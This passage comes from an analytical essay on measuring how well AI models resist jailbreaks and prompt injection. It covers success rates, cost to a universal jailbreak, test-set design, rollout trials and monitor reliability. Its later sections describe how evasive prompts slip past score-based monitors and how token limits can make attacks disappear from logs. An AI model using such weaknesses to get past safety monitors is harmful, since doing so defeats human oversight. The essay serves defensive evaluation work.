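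The rates also depend on how harm is judged. Franco used five judge models from different companies and required four of them to agree. By that rule, Fable 5.1 was the weakest model over the persuasion and tree-search attacks combined, at 8.19%, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8. If one judge had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have been slightly weaker than Fable 5.1, at 10.39% compared with 9.91%. Fable 5 did best under either rule.

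Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the prompts in these two attacks, and Opus 4.8 to 9%. Among the prompts that each model answered, the tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against the search came mostly from its empty replies. But an empty reply stops an attack just as well as a refusal does, so the success rates over all prompts are the better measure of protection. The rates for answered prompts are also based on a different set of prompts for each model.

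A single success rate doesn't show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. OpenAI reports one of its tests as a curve, which plots how often the model gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. The curve shows how much retrying helps an attacker. Suppose two defences each fail on 1% of single attempts. If the first has an independent 1% chance of failing every time, an attacker who tries a request 15 times will beat it 14% of the time. If the second always fails on 1% of requests and never on the rest, trying the same request 15 times is no better than trying it once.

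An improvement can also look larger or smaller depending on whether a test counts single attempts or sets of attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%, which cuts the failure rate to about an eighteenth. In an outside test by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, or to about a third. The internal figure counts single queries, which explains part of the difference. Astra may also have been better prepared for the internal test, which used attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI uses in training. Gray Swan's test allowed repeated attempts but was not fully adaptive, because its 1,810 attacks were a fixed collection.

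### Time and money to the first success

When every defence eventually fails, evaluators can still compare defences by how long skilled testers take to break them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, and found one for biological misuse questions in each system. This took 10 minutes for the first system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new jailbreak and about 40 times as much effort. A pass-or-fail test would have given both systems the same result, since the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

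Two timings can't establish a trend. The two systems may have come from different companies, and the testers' skills may have changed between tests. The improvement was also narrow. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, gives times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break.

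The 10-minute jailbreak was quick because somebody else had already found the weakness. For attackers who copy published jailbreaks, how quickly a developer blocks those jailbreaks may matter more than how long a first success takes.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) give the cost in dollars. In July 2026 they tested four models with 1,000 random combinations of 67 jailbreak techniques, many adapted from public sources, and 500 expert-guided combinations. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

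| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that no universal jailbreak was found for the last two models below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1 in 333 random combinations worked, a tester who tried 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. The bound applies only to this search method. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and an attacker who used them might spend less. Franco's tree search got harmful replies from Fable 5, but only one request at a time, which is compatible with finding no universal jailbreak.

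A single price for each model can also hide opposite changes in different fields. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks for biology fell from 10 to none, while the numbers in the other four fields stayed similar or rose.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

Timm and colleagues warn that people blocked by one model could try others. In the first developer's records, these people look the same as those who gave up. The offset from before-and-after studies would count the attacks that moved, but to calculate it, developers would have to combine their records and recognise the same person on two services.

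The pneumococcal strains that replaced the vaccine's targets were less dangerous, and the same may be true of displaced attackers. The AI Security Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and easy to get, giving everyone else time to prepare. How much time depends on how far the poorly defended models lag behind, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were their developers' flagship models when Timm and colleagues tested them.

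### Why old attacks must stay in the test set

Testing old and new defences against both old and new attacks shows whether the defences or the attacks have changed, as tests of the six SpamAssassin releases did for spam. If some of these combinations are missing, a change in results can be hard to attribute to either side. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with one attacker model, then tested Fable 5.1 months later with a newer one. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, but the newer attacker may have been stronger.

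Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the success rates by a similar factor. But one-shot persuasion succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, while the tree search's rate less than doubled and its success on child-safety requests fell by almost half. Fable 5.1 therefore probably has a real weakness to persuasion, but the newer attacker might just be better at persuading. Franco notes that running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, and that nobody has done so.

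Old attacks belong in the test set because the current defence may be why they are missing from current traffic. By the fifth round of the A, B and C example, A has almost vanished, but only because the filter stops 95% of it. A defender who rebuilt the test set from recent attacks would drop A. A replacement filter that stopped 10% of A, 60% of B and 80% of C would then score 73% on the new test set, compared with 21% for the original filter. But A would succeed against the replacement 90% of the time, more than three times the average, and attackers would soon return to it. An update in the FORK experiment seems to have reopened an old weakness in a similar way.

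OpenAI checks that Astra still resists jailbreaks found in earlier test periods, but it has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models score too well on them. Dropping a test that no longer separates models makes sense if its only purpose is to compare them, but its attacks are still useful for checking that defences haven't regressed. Old attacks also need a separate score, because a growing archive of them would eventually outweigh the new attacks in a combined average.

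### Randomised and staggered rollout

A provider can also test a defence on real attackers by applying it to a random group of users and comparing their attempted and successful attacks with everyone else's. Drift affects both groups alike, so it should not bias the comparison. Assigning whole organisations would usually be better than assigning single accounts, because one attacker may open many accounts.

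Small trials also create little selection pressure, which is a less obvious flaw. Suppose the filter in the A, B and C example protects only some of the targets, and attackers can't tell which. A still works on the unprotected targets, so attackers have little reason to abandon it. The table gives the block rate at the protected targets in the second round, under the same copying rule as before.

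| Share of targets with the filter | Block rate in round two |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81.8% |
| 50% | 76.9% |
| 100% | 44.9% |

The provider would conclude from the 10% trial that the filter holds up well, but the filter's block rate would then fall by almost half after the full release. If attackers can tell which targets have the filter, substitution will exaggerate the benefit, as it can in a before-and-after study.

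A staggered rollout makes both problems easier to see. The provider extends the defence to more groups on random dates and checks whether the block rate in the first group falls as coverage grows. Users who don't have the defence yet serve as the comparison group, so the comparison is possible only until everyone has it. If a single successful attack could be catastrophic, leaving anyone unprotected for a trial would be hard to justify, but the provider could still randomise between two defences.

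### Estimating the attacks that nobody detected

Most of these measures require an estimate of how many attacks got through, which reviewers can get directly by reading a random sample of the traffic that the defence passed. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of a million passed messages and find six attacks. The best estimate is 3,000 missed attacks, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1,100 to 6,500.

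Audits need large samples when attacks are rare. If only one passed message in 100,000 is an attack, a sample of 2,000 will contain none about 98% of the time. The defender can improve the odds by sampling suspicious messages more heavily and weighting the results. If reviewers read one in 10 suspicious messages and one in 1,000 of the rest, each attack they find counts as 10 in the first group and 1,000 in the second. Reviewers can also miss well-disguised attacks, so the result is still likely to be an underestimate.

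Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Two detectors can do the same for attacks. Suppose one flags 200 attacks, the other flags 150, and 100 appear on both lists. The second detector caught half of the first one's attacks. If it catches half of all attacks, its 150 imply a total of 300:

estimated total = (200 × 150) ÷ 100 = 300

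Together the detectors found 250 different attacks, and an estimated 50 escaped both. The calculation assumes that an attack that evades one detector is no more likely than any other to evade the second. Evasive attacks often violate this assumption. If 200 more attacks use a disguise that neither detector can recognise, the true total is 500, but the three counts and the estimate stay the same. False alarms also have to be removed from both lists first.

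Leong tested how often a second classifier catches what the first one misses. An automated search produced 49 evasive prompts by adding text to harmful prompts until a small classifier scored them as safe. Llama Guard 3, which the search had not targeted, flagged 37 of them, and the best alternative flagged 46.

Suppose 100 plain attacks arrive alongside these 49, and each detector independently catches 90% of the plain ones. With Llama Guard 3 as the second detector, the estimated total is about 141, close to the true 149. If all 49 had escaped both detectors, the estimate would be 100. The method therefore works best when attackers have tuned their attacks to one detector and don't know about the other. When Leong gave the search full access to two related classifiers, the search got both scores below the threshold on 11 of 20 prompts.

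### Alarms for a change in the traffic

A defender can also watch the classifier's scores for signs that the traffic has changed. One of Leong's monitors compares the last 100 or 200 scores with a sample from harmless traffic and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. In tests where each stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, it detected the change without a false alarm in 694 of 800 runs. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 prompts on average. But the switch in these tests was far larger than any change most services would ever face.

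The monitor did badly on the attacks that matter most for selection, which are those that fool the classifier it tracked. When the new prompts were of this kind, it missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. That rate isn't reliable, because the runs reused the same 22 prompts and the software had cut the disguise off four of them. But the cause is general. An attack that the classifier scores as harmless looks like harmless traffic to any monitor that uses only the scores.

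When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, such as programming questions and creative writing, the monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. In a simulation, attacks had to make up about a fifth of the traffic before the monitor detected them reliably. A method that adds up small differences over time could detect attacks at 4% of traffic, but it needed about 930 prompts. An alarm is therefore a good reason to start an audit, but the lack of one is poor evidence that attackers haven't changed their behaviour.

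A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. Leong found that models which reason before they answer sometimes reached their token limit and returned no score. For OpenAI's o3, a limit of 46 tokens was enough to get a valid score for half of the harmless prompts, but half of the attacks needed 117. If the software records a missing score as "safe", a limit between those two numbers will remove many attacks from the log while most harmless prompts still get valid scores.

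### The strongest attacker or the usual one

Researchers disagree about which attackers a test should represent. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by how well it resists the strongest possible attacker, who knows its design and has no artificial limit on computing power. In their view, a defence doesn't offer true computational security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. They cite research on image classifiers, where variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

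*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) proves, for simulated computer networks, that restricting what the attacker may do can never reduce the number of situations in which the defender can stay safe, and may increase it. A test with a limited attacker can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is, but not weaker.

Gilmer and colleagues objected to this emphasis in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that most papers on such defences studied abstract games unconnected to a specific security problem, and asked researchers to spell out what an attacker wants and can do. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argued that actual attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that threat models should account for costs. The crude prompt injections Google found on public web pages are consistent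 with this.

Their best argument is that worst-case tests often can't help anyone choose between defences. If the strongest attacker can break every available defence, a buyer learns nothing from seeing each one fail, but can learn from seeing that one takes 10 minutes to break and another takes seven hours. Even networks with the same guarantee can perform very differently. Hsain and Almuhammadi certified two network layouts as defensible, but when attacker and defender both learned by playing, one layout kept an average of 22.7% of its computers clean and the other 80.7%.

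Attackers use simple tactics because those still work against today's defences. A defence that stops them gives attackers a reason to change tactics or copy someone more inventive. Sophisticated attacks are also becoming easier to produce, since Franco's came from freely available models running on local hardware, with no human expert involved. A realistic test therefore has to include attackers who will appear only after the defence is in place.

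Success rates at several attempt budgets, combined with an estimate of how many attackers have each budget, show what share of attackers a defence lets through. Suppose defence X fails against 1% of people who try once and 95% of those who try 300 times, while defence Y fails against 5% and 60%. If 99% of attackers try once and the rest try 300 times, X lets through about 1.9% of attackers and Y about 5.6%.

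A mail provider should choose X, because the harm from spam grows with the number of messages that arrive. A developer worried about help with biological weapons should prefer Y, because the few people who persist account for most of the danger. If that developer is deciding whether to release the model at all, it should use the worst-case result, and it may find that neither defence is good enough. Realistic measures suit decisions that are easy to reverse, such as where to set a threshold or which filter to buy for the coming year.
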